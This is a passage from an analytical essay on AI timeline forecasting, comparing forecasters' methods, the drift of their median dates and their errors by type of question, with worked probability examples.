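
Since then, revenue has grown much faster than Erdil expected. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualised revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, and Todd reports that the first two alone had $100 billion by July 2026. That is 7.6 doublings short of $20 trillion. At the pace of early 2026, one doubling every four months, revenue would reach $20 trillion in early 2029. If growth instead slowed by Erdil's 30% with each doubling, it would take about 11 years, until 2037. This calculation uses the AI companies' revenue instead of Nvidia's, so it doesn't exactly repeat Erdil's, but it suggests that his method would now give a date well before 2045.

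Erdil also expected no substantial acceleration in algorithmic progress until AI had automated much of the economy. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace is evidence against this, to the extent that AI caused the doubling. Epoch AI's tests of six models on its own staff's tasks support him, since none of the models met the employee standard on any task. But revenue, the measure he chose, has been more consistent with the earlier date.

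Lifland and Erdil are also closer than their medians suggest. In the ranges Lifland and colleagues published in August 2026, his median for the Automated Coder milestone was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. Erdil gave a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work by 2035. Kokotajlo, who uses the same model as Lifland, disagrees with Erdil much more sharply, since he was 90% sure of an Automated Coder by April 2030.

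### Predictable drift

If forecasters expect their dates to keep moving earlier, they should move them now. Suppose someone gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035, and thinks next year's evidence is equally likely to be encouraging or discouraging. If encouraging evidence would raise her figure to 55%, discouraging evidence must lower it to 25%, because today's probability has to equal the average of the ones she expects to hold later:

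p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₂

Here q is the chance of encouraging evidence, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities she would hold after encouraging and discouraging evidence. If she expects her probability after seeing the evidence to average more than 40%, her current estimate of 40% is too low.

The rule applies to probabilities, but a median date can drift later without any error by the forecaster. If AGI has a 6.7% chance of arriving each year, the median is ten years away. Each year without AGI moves that date one year later, even if the forecaster learns nothing else. Muehlhauser found that forecasts up to 2016 drifted later by about a year per year, but this doesn't prove that they were unsound. Forecasters need new evidence to move a median earlier, because the passing of time alone never does so.

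Since 2020, most medians have moved earlier. The Metaculus median went from about 2070 to about 2033, and the researchers' date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The forecasting methods are not very independent, since all the forecasters were watching the same AI systems. This weakens Sarma and colleagues' view that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence.

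The forecasts have also moved less steadily than the overall change suggests. Metaculus' median was about 2031 at the end of 2024 and moved slightly later over the following year or so. The AI Futures Project's dates also moved later in 2025, when Greenblatt found that progress had been slower than he had thought possible. When the project's dates moved earlier again in April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Someone who predicted at the end of 2024 that the dates would keep moving earlier would have been wrong about the next year.

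A run of surprises can also look like bias. Todd was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. Suppose a forecaster in that position gave it a 50% chance, then saw three results that were each twice as likely if the faster progress was lasting than if it wasn't. Her probability would rise to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. She would revise in the same direction every time without making a mistake. If progress had slowed, three equally strong results in the other direction would have lowered her probability to 11%.

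But it is also a mistake to respond too little to each piece of evidence, and Mowshowitz describes many of the November revisions as people correcting that mistake. Tadepalli thinks people are now updating too quickly, and calls their updates "suspiciously asymmetric". Many forecasters still have further to move towards earlier dates if Mowshowitz is right, but their next revisions should on average be towards later dates if Tadepalli is. The record since 2020 doesn't settle who is right, because it could reflect a single large surprise that everyone shared.

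### Errors by type of question

Forecasters have not made the same error about everything.

| Type of question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, several years ahead | Panel's experts: 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | Much too slow |
| Benchmarks, one year ahead | AI Digest readers: five scores for the end of 2025 | Two almost exact, two too low, one too high | Small, mostly too slow |
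| Mathematics | Researchers: a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem by about 2054 | September 2026 | Much too slow |
| Revenue | *AI 2027*: $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too slow |
| General pace | *AI 2027* | 70% to 90% of the predicted pace | Too fast |
| Physical tasks | Researchers: robots fold laundry by about 2022 | Missed | Too fast |
| Public concern | AI Digest readers: 2% of Americans name technology as the country's main problem | 0.6% | Too high |
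| Employment and growth | Most forecasters: no large effect by 2026 | No large effect | About right |

Benchmarks, mathematics and revenue all concern work on a computer, or what people pay for it. Within that kind of work, forecasters have underestimated AI most where results are easy to check. For example, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that the time horizon on large, easily checked software tasks now seems to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected it to be about four times as long.

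Hong and colleagues give some reasons why benchmark scores improve faster than AI's economic impact. Many benchmarks include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. But revenue also beat the forecasts, so customers must find the models more useful than forecasters expected, and these problems with benchmarks can't fully explain the forecasting errors.

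The forecasts about employment and growth deserve less credit than they seem to, because "no large effect" is the normal result in any year and a forecaster could be right without understanding AI. Large effects could also come long after the capability arrives. Sarma and colleagues report that after American factories began to adopt electricity, sector-wide productivity gains took another two to four decades, though software spreads much faster.

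The errors are a reason to move late dates for software agents earlier, but they give little reason to move Erdil's date for 5% growth earlier.

### From one year to twenty

In the AI Digest survey, accuracy over one year did not separate forecasters who expected early dates from those who expected late ones. Research on political forecasts suggests that skill declines as people forecast further ahead, at a rate that depends on the subject. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy fell faster over longer periods on subjects where specialists had no advantage at short range. Borders and the set of countries with nuclear weapons change slowly and AI changes quickly, so accuracy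 about AI may well decline sooner.

Muehlhauser cites a review of past technology forecasts which suggests that extending measured trends usually works better than any other method, including expert judgement. But forecasters still have to choose which trend to extend. Erdil used revenue and Lifland used benchmark progress, and in April 2025 their median estimates were 14 years apart.

Small errors in the assumed pace of progress also grow over time. If one forecaster thinks the time horizon doubles every four months and another thinks it doubles every seven, their forecasts differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year and about 86 after five. METR's intervals are so wide that the first year's result could easily fit both forecasts.

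The forecast of SAR in 2027 is more useful than most because it can be checked soon, though SAR's arrival would be stronger evidence than its absence. Suppose someone considers two views equally likely, one giving SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and the other 3%. If SAR arrives, she should be about 95% confident in the first view. If it doesn't, she should be only about 71% confident in the second, because under the first view there was a 40% chance of a later date.
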